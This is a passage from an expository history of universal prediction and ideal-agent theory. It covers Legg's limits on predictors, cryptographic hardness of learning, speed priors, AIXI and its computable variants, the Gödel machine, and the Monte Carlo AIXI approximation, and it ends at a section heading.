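Putnam had shown that every predictor a computer can run fails on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complicated that sequence has to be. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted it as having learned a sequence if it made no mistakes after some point, however late.

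Even so, the answer is discouraging. The sequence ω that Putnam's method builds against a predictor p is at most slightly more complex than p, because its program is just p plus a few lines that reverse each prediction. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. It cannot learn ω, so ω must be more complex than n:

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p)+c$$

A predictor that covers every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity must therefore have about a million bits of complexity itself.

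Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this size exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. No general procedure can calculate h, but a predictor with the right value built in would take only a little more than n bits. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed far enough to include that symbol, then copies one whose output matches the data so far. Eventually only the programs that print forever get far enough, and the predictor stops making mistakes. For n = 1,000, this means running more than 10³⁰⁰ programs.

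The limit still holds when computing time counts, because reversing a prediction takes almost no time. If a predictor needs one second per symbol, a program can generate the sequence that defeats it in barely more than one second per symbol.

So a short, practical program that learns everything is impossible, but simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will eventually succeed on a million random bits followed by zeros. Generating the sequence in Legg's proof requires running the predictor that fails on it, and nothing suggests that nature or the economy produces such sequences often. K(p) also counts everything the predictor contains when the sequence begins, including what it kept from earlier data, so a short training program becomes a long predictor after learning from a large collection of text. The theorem is therefore compatible with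 an elegant learning algorithm, as long as most of the finished system's content comes from data.

Legg also concluded that, for any consistent set of axioms for mathematics, there is a level of complexity beyond which the axioms cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. If they could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found a predictor certified for a level of, say, a trillion bits, and print it. But a predictor that powerful must itself be too complex for a short program to print. People who wanted such a system would have to judge it by a weaker guarantee or by testing it.

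### Learning in a reasonable time

In Valiant's definition, a learner receives random examples of an unknown rule, such as emails labeled as spam or not spam. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. Its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. Such a learner is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

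The number of examples is often the easy part. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey this field and give a standard proof from 1987. Consider a hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. The probability that it gets m random examples right is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If there are |H| hypotheses on the list, the probability that any bad one gets them all right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

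$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose each hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down. Then 724 examples are enough to give 95% confidence that any hypothesis on the list that fits them all has an error of at most 10%. This is a rigorous form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, but it works equally well for any list of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, natural or strange. It also assumes that some hypothesis on the list fits, so the no-free-lunch problem remains.

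Finding the hypothesis can be much harder, though fast methods exist for some families. For rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, linear programming, a standard optimization technique, finds suitable weights in polynomial time. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast method exists for the family of all functions that small circuits can compute.

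A modern cipher uses a 128-bit key to turn a block of text into scrambled output. Suppose a learner has to predict the first bit of the output for each block without knowing the key. There are 2¹²⁸ hypotheses, one for each key, so by the formula above 918 examples contain enough information to learn the rule to 90% accuracy. But trying every key at a trillion keys a second would take about ten billion billion years, and nobody has published a method fast enough to be practical.

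The general argument shows that a learner could be used to break codes. Suppose a black box contains either a cipher with a secret key or a table of random bits, and the learner sees some examples from the box before being tested on a new input. With random bits, it will be right half the time. If it is right noticeably more often with the cipher, it can be used to tell the two apart, which no fast program can do if the cipher is secure. So if secure ciphers exist, no fast program can learn all small circuits, even to an accuracy slightly better than guessing. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant extended this result to much simpler families, including shallow circuits that resemble small neural networks, assuming that problems such as breaking RSA encryption are hard.

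In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Levin connected cryptography with Solomonoff's problem of continuing a sequence. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to run backwards on typical outputs, and secure ciphers of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions do. Suppose an unknown but reasonably fast program has generated some data using coin flips. To predict what comes next, we could look for a program and a series of coin flips that would have produced the data so far, then let the program continue. That search amounts to running a function backwards. If there are no one-way functions, a fast program can do it for typical data, but ciphers of this kind can't be secure. If there are one-way functions, somebody can build a generator whose output has a short explanation that no fast predictor can exploit.

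Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks by difficulty, from predicting a typical small circuit slightly better than chance to extrapolating sequences from any efficient source. A fast method for one task yields a fast method for every easier one. If secure cryptography exists, even the easiest task has no fast method. All five become feasible if there is a fast way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. Unlike K(x), this quantity is computable, but the obvious search for it is extremely slow. The study of how hard it is to measure complexity is called meta-complexity, and it makes the old link between learning and compression precise for machines with limited time. Nobody yet knows whether fast compression in this sense would also give fast methods for planning and other search problems.

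These results concern unrestricted circuits, including ones designed to be unlearnable. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the methods in practical use come with no such guarantee and do not break ciphers, so their success does not contradict the hardness results. Those results rule out a fast learner that can learn everything a fast program can generate, but not one that can learn physics, languages and people's habits, none of which has a secret key as far as anyone knows.

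### What remains unproved in December 2026

All these hardness results assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). It is easy to check that 300 given Facebook users are all friends with one another, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group. The question was still open on December 3, and Fortnow does not expect AI to settle it soon.

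Another widely used assumption failed in the autumn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, concerns a problem called 3-SAT, in which one has to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is roughly

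$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent is smaller than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough, but only just. Many theorems showed that a problem takes a certain amount of time if the hypothesis is true. Their conclusions may still be true, but these theorems no longer support them. The new algorithm gives no new result for problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and it is far from a fast method for every problem in NP.

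The cryptographic limits on learning don't depend on that hypothesis, so they stand for now. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) expected AI companies to release a major theoretical advance in code-breaking soon, but not one that would pose an imminent danger to systems in use. He treated talk of anything worse as rumour. At the end of November, Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA. Such an attack would undermine only the results that assume RSA is secure. All small circuits would become learnable only if every candidate one-way function failed.

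Other news from November fits the usual expectation that P and NP differ. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computing the permanent, a quantity defined for an n-by-n grid of numbers, therefore takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n. Theorists have regarded VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

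### Theories that count the cost of computing

None of this prevents a theory from defining the best learner among those that a given machine can run. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is the most direct attempt. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that fit on machine M, and let V be the average score a program achieves when it runs on M in environments of type E. The bounded-optimal program is

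$$l^* = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists, and unlike AIXI it can run.

Their main example was a mail-sorting machine that has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. It has several recognition rules, and the slower ones are more accurate. They showed how to work out which rules to run, and in what order, from the speed and accuracy of each rule and the probability of each deadline. When the deadlines are unknown, the machine can run a version of the rule that takes one second, then one that takes two, then four, and so on. After the first run, the latest completed run has always had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. The looser definition is useful here because it allows such a constant factor.

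But the designer of the mail sorter already has the recognition rules and knows what letters look like. A general learner has neither, and the choice of E raises the question of inductive bias again. Finding the best program may also take far more computing than running it. Bounded optimality is a good definition of what an engineer should want, but so far it has been much less helpful for building such a program.

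Speed priors change Solomonoff's predictor instead. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002, and in 2016 Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter analysed a variant:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Levin's search trades length against time at the same rate.

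Speed priors give a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's prior. Suppose that a 100-bit program generates the data and needs t² steps to print the first t symbols. After a million symbols the program's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ divided by 10¹², so the predictor's total loss is at most about 140 bits. Under Solomonoff's prior the loss would stay below 100 bits forever, but here the limit grows with the logarithm of t. Filan and colleagues proved that their prior learns to predict data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. They also showed that a computer can calculate their prior, unlike Solomonoff's, but the time they could guarantee was doubly exponential. No polynomial-time method exists, so the prior is impractical on real machines. If there were such a method, reversing its predictions would give a sequence that is quick to generate but that the prior fails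 to learn, contradicting their proof.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, measures data instead of defining a learner. Among all models that can run within a time limit T, it uses the one that minimizes the model's length plus its expected log loss on the data. That model's length is the data's epiplexity, and its expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy is the amount that looks like noise to that observer.

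A good pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from Kolmogorov complexity. A short program and a short key produce the whole output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But an observer with limited time and no key can do no better than to model the output as coin flips, so for that observer it contains almost nothing to learn and about one bit of noise per symbol. Computation can also add structure, whereas in the classical theories running a fixed program on existing data adds practically no information. For example, chess games that a strong program produced after long searches contain patterns that a learner with limited time could not have worked out from the rules.

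Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a network's training run by adding up how far the loss at each step is above the final loss. When they compared datasets, higher estimates tended to go with better performance on new kinds of task. The estimates could help a developer choose training data, but the method takes the learning algorithm as given.

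## 2000 to 2007: AIXI and the Gödel machine, two designs for an ideal agent

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't choose actions. For an agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves, mathematicians had largely solved the problem of choosing actions by the 1950s, when Richard Bellman worked out equations for planning a long series of decisions. The agent considers every possible course of events, weights each one by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. An agent that has to learn how its environment works doesn't know those probabilities.

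In 2000 Hutter kept the planning equations and replaced the known probabilities with Solomonoff's universal prior, extended to programs that respond to actions. He called the agent AIXI, after the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the universal mixture of hypotheses. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) presents AIXI as a definition of the problem AI researchers are trying to solve. He points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but not driving, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver solves.

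### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI in a single line. In cycle k, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

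Each q is a program that could be the environment. The universal computer U runs it, feeds it the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. The last sum includes only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce one particular imagined future. As in Solomonoff induction, a program of length ℓ(q) has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

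The square bracket is the total reward in that imagined future, from now until the end of the agent's life. The sums to its left average over what the environment might do, and the maxima represent the agent's choices. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, but it assumes its opponent will make the most damaging reply, while AIXI averages over all replies according to their weight. The "arg max" means the formula returns the best action rather than its value. The agent takes that action, sees what happens and repeats the calculation.

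The agent's forecasts improve without a separate learning rule, because any program that wrongly predicts an observation drops out of the formula's last sum.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each cycle, the agent must consider about a million possible futures over ten cycles and about a trillion over twenty. It also needs a weight for each future, which no computer can calculate exactly.

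### Exploration, teaching and the horizon

Suppose AIXI has two levers and m rounds left. It already knows that lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Among the programs that fit its experience, some have lever B always giving a reward of 1, and others have it always giving 0. After rescaling, the first group has a total weight of ¼ and the second has a total weight of ¾.

On a single pull, B is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0.5. But one pull of B shows the agent which kind of environment it is in. If B pays, the agent can keep pulling it and collect m in total. If B doesn't pay, the agent has lost one round and can pull A for the other m − 1. The expected total from trying B first is therefore

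$$\tfrac14\,m+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12\,(m-1)=0.625\,m-0.375$$

Always pulling A is worth 0.5 per round. With two rounds left, staying with A is worth more than trying B (1 versus 0.875). With three rounds left, both are worth 1.5. With ten rounds left, trying B first is worth more than staying with A (5.875 versus 5). Waiting one round to try B would lower its value to 5.75, so the agent tries B at once.

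People who build reinforcement-learning systems often add a rule that makes the agent explore, for example by acting at random one time in ten. AIXI doesn't need such a rule, because its planning calculation already includes the value of what the agent may learn from an action.

An agent learns slowly from rewards alone, since the result of a whole game of chess carries at most a bit or two of information. Hutter argues that AIXI would also learn from a teacher's examples, although it wasn't designed to. Suppose a teacher shows it many objects with their names, then an object without a name, and rewards the right answer. The shortest programs that predict the examples have to contain the relation between objects and names, even before AIXI receives a reward. It then only has to learn from rewards to answer with the name, which takes very few bits. Developers of frontier models divide training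 similarly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Hutter's argument is informal, but it seems sound.

The agent's lifetime m is harder to justify. In the lever example, the best action depends on whether two rounds are left or ten, and Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Reducing each reward by a fixed percentage per cycle only replaces one arbitrary timescale with another. Letting the horizon grow with the agent's age avoids choosing a fixed timescale. Hutter remarks that people of age k rarely plan more than k years ahead.

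An agent with an infinite horizon can fail to get any reward, even if it knows the rules perfectly. Hutter imagines a job in which √l days of work in a row earn l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. An agent that will live forever can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more first, so it never stops working and gets no reward.

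### What Hutter proved

AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes expected reward under the universal prior, so it needs little proof that no other agent scores higher on this measure. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of the total reward it would be expected to collect in each one multiplied by that environment's weight.

That describes an average, and AIXI may do badly in its actual environment. In the ten-round example, the agent tries lever B, and if B pays nothing, the agent finishes with 4.5, while one that never experiments would have collected 5.

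Solomonoff had a stronger guarantee for prediction, where the total error is limited in every computable environment. Hutter uses a small example to show why agents can't have the same guarantee. An agent faces two doors. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0, with no way back from either. In a second environment the doors are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in gets the maximum reward, but one that doesn't know must pick the same door in both or toss a coin, so it risks hell in at least one of them. A forecaster can recover from a bad guess because the guess doesn't change what comes next.

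Even when mistakes are reversible, learning can be very slow. If only one of about a million buttons brings any reward, describing the right one takes 20 bits. For a sequence that takes 20 bits to specify, Solomonoff's theorem limits the predictor's total squared error to about 7. But an agent may have to press nearly all the buttons, and in general the number of mistakes can grow like 2 to the power of the environment's complexity. Any agent that starts without information about the button has the same problem, so this isn't a fault in AIXI.

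Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has positive weight, so such an agent would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average. But this property is almost meaningless, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every policy, even one of doing nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

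A more useful theorem concerns agents built like AIXI but with a smaller class of environments in the mixture. If any agent can learn to do as well, in the long run, as one that knew the environment from the start, the agent built for that class will too. Classes where this is possible include slot machines with fixed odds, repeated games, and environments with a fixed set of states in which the agent can always get back to where it was. The theorem doesn't establish how long this learning takes.

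In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter labels the statement that AIXI is "universally optimal" a claim and writes that he expects it to be true. He also suggests that one could treat AIXI as optimal by construction, as statisticians do with policies for playing slot machines whose odds are unknown. They choose a prior over the odds, calculate the policy with the highest expected winnings, and call that policy optimal. This seems the most defensible reading, but it means that AIXI is only as good as its prior, so any doubt about whether the prior is really universal also applies to AIXI.

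### A measure of intelligence with AIXI at the top

Legg and Hutter collected some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and V is the expected total reward that π collects in environment μ. Limiting the total to 1 removes the need for a horizon, because each environment determines how its reward is spread over time. The environment also determines what brings reward, so the goal is part of it.

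An agent that acts at random gets a low score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than even a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to specify, perfect play adds less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to Deep Blue's score. The crude learner gets some reward in a vast number of environments, many of them simple. A longer memory raises its score by letting it notice patterns, such as reward that comes from alternating between two actions. Planning ahead also raises the score. On a playground slide where climbing brings no reward and sliding down brings a lot, an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

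The measure rewards sensible choices more than lucky ones. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes wins the note. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent player still does better on average across all environments, because environments without the gun are simpler and the measure gives simpler environments more weight.

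AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter count anything that chooses actions as an agent, even a person pushing buttons, so no person or organization could score higher. In this sense AIXI is a superintelligence by definition.

AIXI's top rank doesn't settle much. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's own equations, so AIXI could hardly have failed to come first. The measure may still capture what people mean by intelligence, but the argument for that has to rest on the informal definition and the sensible ranking of simple agents, not on AIXI's position.

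The score also depends on the universal computer used to measure complexity. An odd but valid choice could give chess a one-bit program. Chess would then have a weight of ½, and Deep Blue could earn half of the available marks. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same computer as the measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Nobody can calculate the score, because K is uncomputable, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents. Even an exact score for AIXI would not be evidence that anyone can build such an agent.

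### Versions that a computer could run

AIXI has no limit on computing time, so it could break ciphers that defeat every fast learner. Hutter gives the example of RSA encryption, which a short program can break by factoring the public key. AIXI would therefore need very little experience before it could read encrypted messages.

Hutter's computable version is called AIXItl, where t limits the time each candidate program may take per cycle and l limits its length in bits. The agent runs every program within those limits and chooses the best one, so it needs a way to compare them before it acts. In each cycle, every program therefore outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. To stop programs from printing huge estimates, Hutter admits only those that provably never overestimate their expected reward under the universal prior.

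The agent first checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs for which it finds a valid one. Then, in each cycle, it runs all the programs it kept, takes the action with the highest estimate and observes the result. Its estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ time. If the programs are at most 50 bits long, about six characters of text, and each may run for one second, a single action could take about 36 million years. The preparation takes even longer, because the number of possible proofs doubles with each extra bit and a proof about a program is normally longer than the program.

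The guarantee also has gaps. AIXItl would ignore a program that acts extremely well but cannot give a high estimate that anyone can prove. This probably applies to most trained neural networks. Hutter also worries about switching programs in the middle of a task, since a good chess player may find it very hard to take over a game that somebody else started with another plan.

In 2002 Hutter published a related method for problems with a precise definition, such as factoring numbers, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Levin's search can be slower than the best program by an enormous factor. Hutter reduced that factor to 5 by searching through proofs instead of programs. His algorithm works through the proofs in a formal system, looking for one which shows that some program p solves the problem correctly and finishes within a certain time. Meanwhile, it spends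 most of its effort on running the program with the best time limit proved so far. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total time on an input x as

$$5\,t_p(x)+d\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c$$

The first term is five times the proven time limit for p, and the second accounts for the time needed to compute that limit for this input. The constants c and d depend on p but not on x.

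Suppose somebody discovers a factoring program in 2050 that provably takes at most a minute on a certain number. Hutter's algorithm, unchanged since 2002, would need about five minutes plus the time from the other two terms. The algorithm is also short, because it contains only the definition of the problem and a procedure for checking proofs. So one of the shortest programs for a problem is also nearly the fastest on large enough inputs.

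The constant c can be enormous because it includes the time it takes to find the proof. A proof of only 200 bits is one of about 10⁶⁰ candidates, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10³⁴ years to check them all. In theory, the search time stops mattering once the inputs are so large that the calculation itself takes much longer.

Both results belong to bounded theory, but their constants give them little practical use. Hutter says he has reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions" and accepts that in practice one should supply special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them. His view of how to build a machine is therefore close to Minsky's, though they disagree on whether intelligence has a simple definition.

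Hutter also raises the more serious possibility that evolution, through an immense amount of computation, has stored results in our genes that no short program could work out again in a reasonable time. If so, nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of intelligence, and the important part of the algorithm would have to come from data about evolved minds. He doesn't claim to know whether this is true.

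### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a colleague of Hutter's at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, thought that AIXItl and the fastest algorithm shared a weakness. Each has a fixed outer procedure, so it can never remove its own inefficiency. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical slowdown at far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites, if it first proves that the change is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

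The machine starts with two programs that share its computer. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, normally the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The clock keeps running during the search, so time spent on proofs counts against utility.

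The search tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that depends on its length, as in Levin's search. Every candidate rewrite comes with an attempt to prove a statement of this form:

$$u[\text{switch to the new code at time } t_1]\;>\;u[\text{do not switch at time } t_1]$$

When the machine has such a proof, it checks that t₁ has not passed, waits until t₁ and hands control to the new code. The new code may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

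Schmidhuber gives an example in which the Gödel machine's initial learning method is AIXItl. Suppose pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward, and the machine has this fact as an axiom. AIXItl would spend the machine's whole life on its preparations without earning any reward. But a short proof shows that it is better to stop preparing and press the lever, so the machine overwrites AIXItl with a few lines of code that do this. It may even delete its proof searcher, which is now a waste of time. A more typical rewrite might double the speed of one step in the proof search. To justify that rewrite, the machine would only need to prove that making it is better than not making it, without calculating the exact expected reward.

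Schmidhuber's main theorem implies that the machine loses no expected utility by accepting the first proven improvement instead of waiting for a better one. "Do not switch" means continuing to run the present code, which would keep searching for other rewrites, so its utility already includes the prospect of finding something better. If waiting had a higher expected value, the statement that switching is better would be false, and a consistent set of axioms wouldn't prove it. The same reasoning covers improvements to the way the machine improves itself, so the machine doesn't need a separate level of control above each one.

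The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting, as judged by the machine's utility function and axioms. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever make a rewrite, or that the final program will be close to the best for its hardware. Gödel's results imply that some useful rewrites have no proof, and a machine with limited time will also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists. That isn't quite right, because people often adopt unproven improvements after trying them out.

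Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Engineers can describe its hardware and initial code exactly, so these are much easier to put into axioms than the environment. The axiom that the environment is computable is safe, but on its own it is little help in proving whether a new way of learning would earn more reward next year. Stronger axioms make proofs easier, but they may be false, and then a rewrite with a flawless proof could still be harmful. Schmidhuber would allow axioms about probabilities, which covers ordinary uncertainty, but somebody still has to choose the set of possible environments and their weights, as with AIXI.

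The other obstacle is the time the search takes. In principle the machine can remove the huge slowdown it starts with, but not until it has found the first useful proof. That proof is short for the lever. Nobody knows how long the shortest proof would be for a change that would make a capable learning system more capable, or whether one exists.

Schmidhuber had already built self-modifying learners that didn't need proofs. They tried a change, measured whether they then earned reward faster over the long run, and undid the change if they didn't. He considered the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory, because a measurement can't show that a change is the best one available. But later self-improving systems have mostly relied on tests rather than proofs.

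## From 2007: flaws in AIXI, repairs and working approximations

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, could need millions of years to choose one action, so it was still unclear whether the theory could help anyone build an agent. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) showed that the theory could. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the outline of the AIXI formula but replaces the two parts that require so much computation.

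### A version of AIXI that runs

AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW considers only context trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the bits just before it. A very small tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.9 if the last bit was 0, and with probability 0.2 if it was 1. Larger trees use more of the preceding bits where that helps. The agent estimates the probabilities by counting how often 0 and 1 have followed each context so far.

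There are 26 such trees that look back at most three bits and 458,330 that look back at most five. The agent looked back 32 to 96 bits, too far for it to list every tree. But context tree weighting, a method from data compression, uses the branches the trees share to average all their predictions exactly. Its computing time per bit grows only in proportion to the number of bits it looks back. As in Solomonoff induction, simpler trees start with more weight.

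The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of adding up all of them. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already done well in Go programs. Before each action, the agent draws between 250 and 25,000 futures from its own model, depending on the task, with more samples for actions that have looked good so far. It then takes the action with the highest average reward. With enough samples, these averages approach the values that the full calculation would give.

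Veness and colleagues tested it on eight small tasks without telling it any rules. In the "tiger" task, one door hides gold and the other hides a tiger. Opening the gold's door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. Opening the other door after listening once earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. If the agent listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door, that location is right about 97% of the time, and opening the other door earns about 6.7 points on average. The agent had to discover all this from its rewards. In a harder version, the agent starts on a chair. It can hear the tiger only while sitting and has to stand up to open a door, but the gold is worth 30 points.

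The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed to play nearly optimally, and its average reward per cycle. The last column shows the reward when the agent replaced tree search with a simpler planner that doesn't build a tree of later decisions.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Imagined futures per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
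| Maze with cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Tiger with chair | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent did at least as well as two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where they could be compared. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 points per move. But the agent learned slowly. It needed five million cycles to play well at Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. The simpler planner also did about as well on most tasks, which Veness and colleagues attribute to their modest choice of tasks. So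 apart from the tiger task with the chair, these results are mainly evidence that the predictor works.

They also tried a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only what was near it or in a straight line. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so is rewarded, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. Each cycle of the game takes 26 bits, so a model that uses only the last 96 bits covers fewer than four moves, which may partly explain these failures.

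The restriction to context trees is the agent's main limitation. If a good prediction needs a large tree, the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. The other limitation is that planning leads an agent to explore only if it looks far enough ahead to use what it learns, and MC-AIXI-CTW could feasibly look only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Its designers therefore added the kind of rule that AIXI was supposed to make unnecessary, making the agent act at random much of the time while it was learning. In Pacman, more than a third of its moves were still random after 100,000 cycles.

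### How AIXI can stop exploring too early

Even the exact AIXI doesn't always explore enough. Hutter had conjectured that in every computable environment, AIXI would eventually do as well, on average over time, as an agent that knew the environment. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved this false for AIXI and for any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. As Tor Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

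The example with two levers shows how this happens. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Lever B gives no reward at first, but it may start to give a reward of 1 in some later round. The agent doesn't know whether or when this will happen. To keep the sums simple, suppose the agent always plans for the next 100 rounds.

Let w be the total weight of all hypotheses on which B has started to pay or will do so. A failed test of B costs the agent the 0.5 it would have got from A. A successful test gains at most 0.5 in each of 100 rounds, or 50 in total. So a test is worthwhile only if

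$$50\,w > 0.5\,(1-w)$$

which means that w must be above 1/101. Each failed test rules out every hypothesis on which B would already be paying, and w falls. The weights of all the possible starting rounds add up to a finite number, so after enough failed tests the ones that remain must add up to less than 1/101. From then on the agent never touches B again. If B starts to pay in round one million, the agent gets half of what it could have had, forever.

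The agent hasn't made a mistake by its own standards, since each further test was a bad bet given its prior. Genewein and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a natural end to exploration once AIXI is certain enough. The agent also learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately. But it may stay wrong about actions it doesn't take, and its experience will not correct those errors.

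### The dogmatic prior

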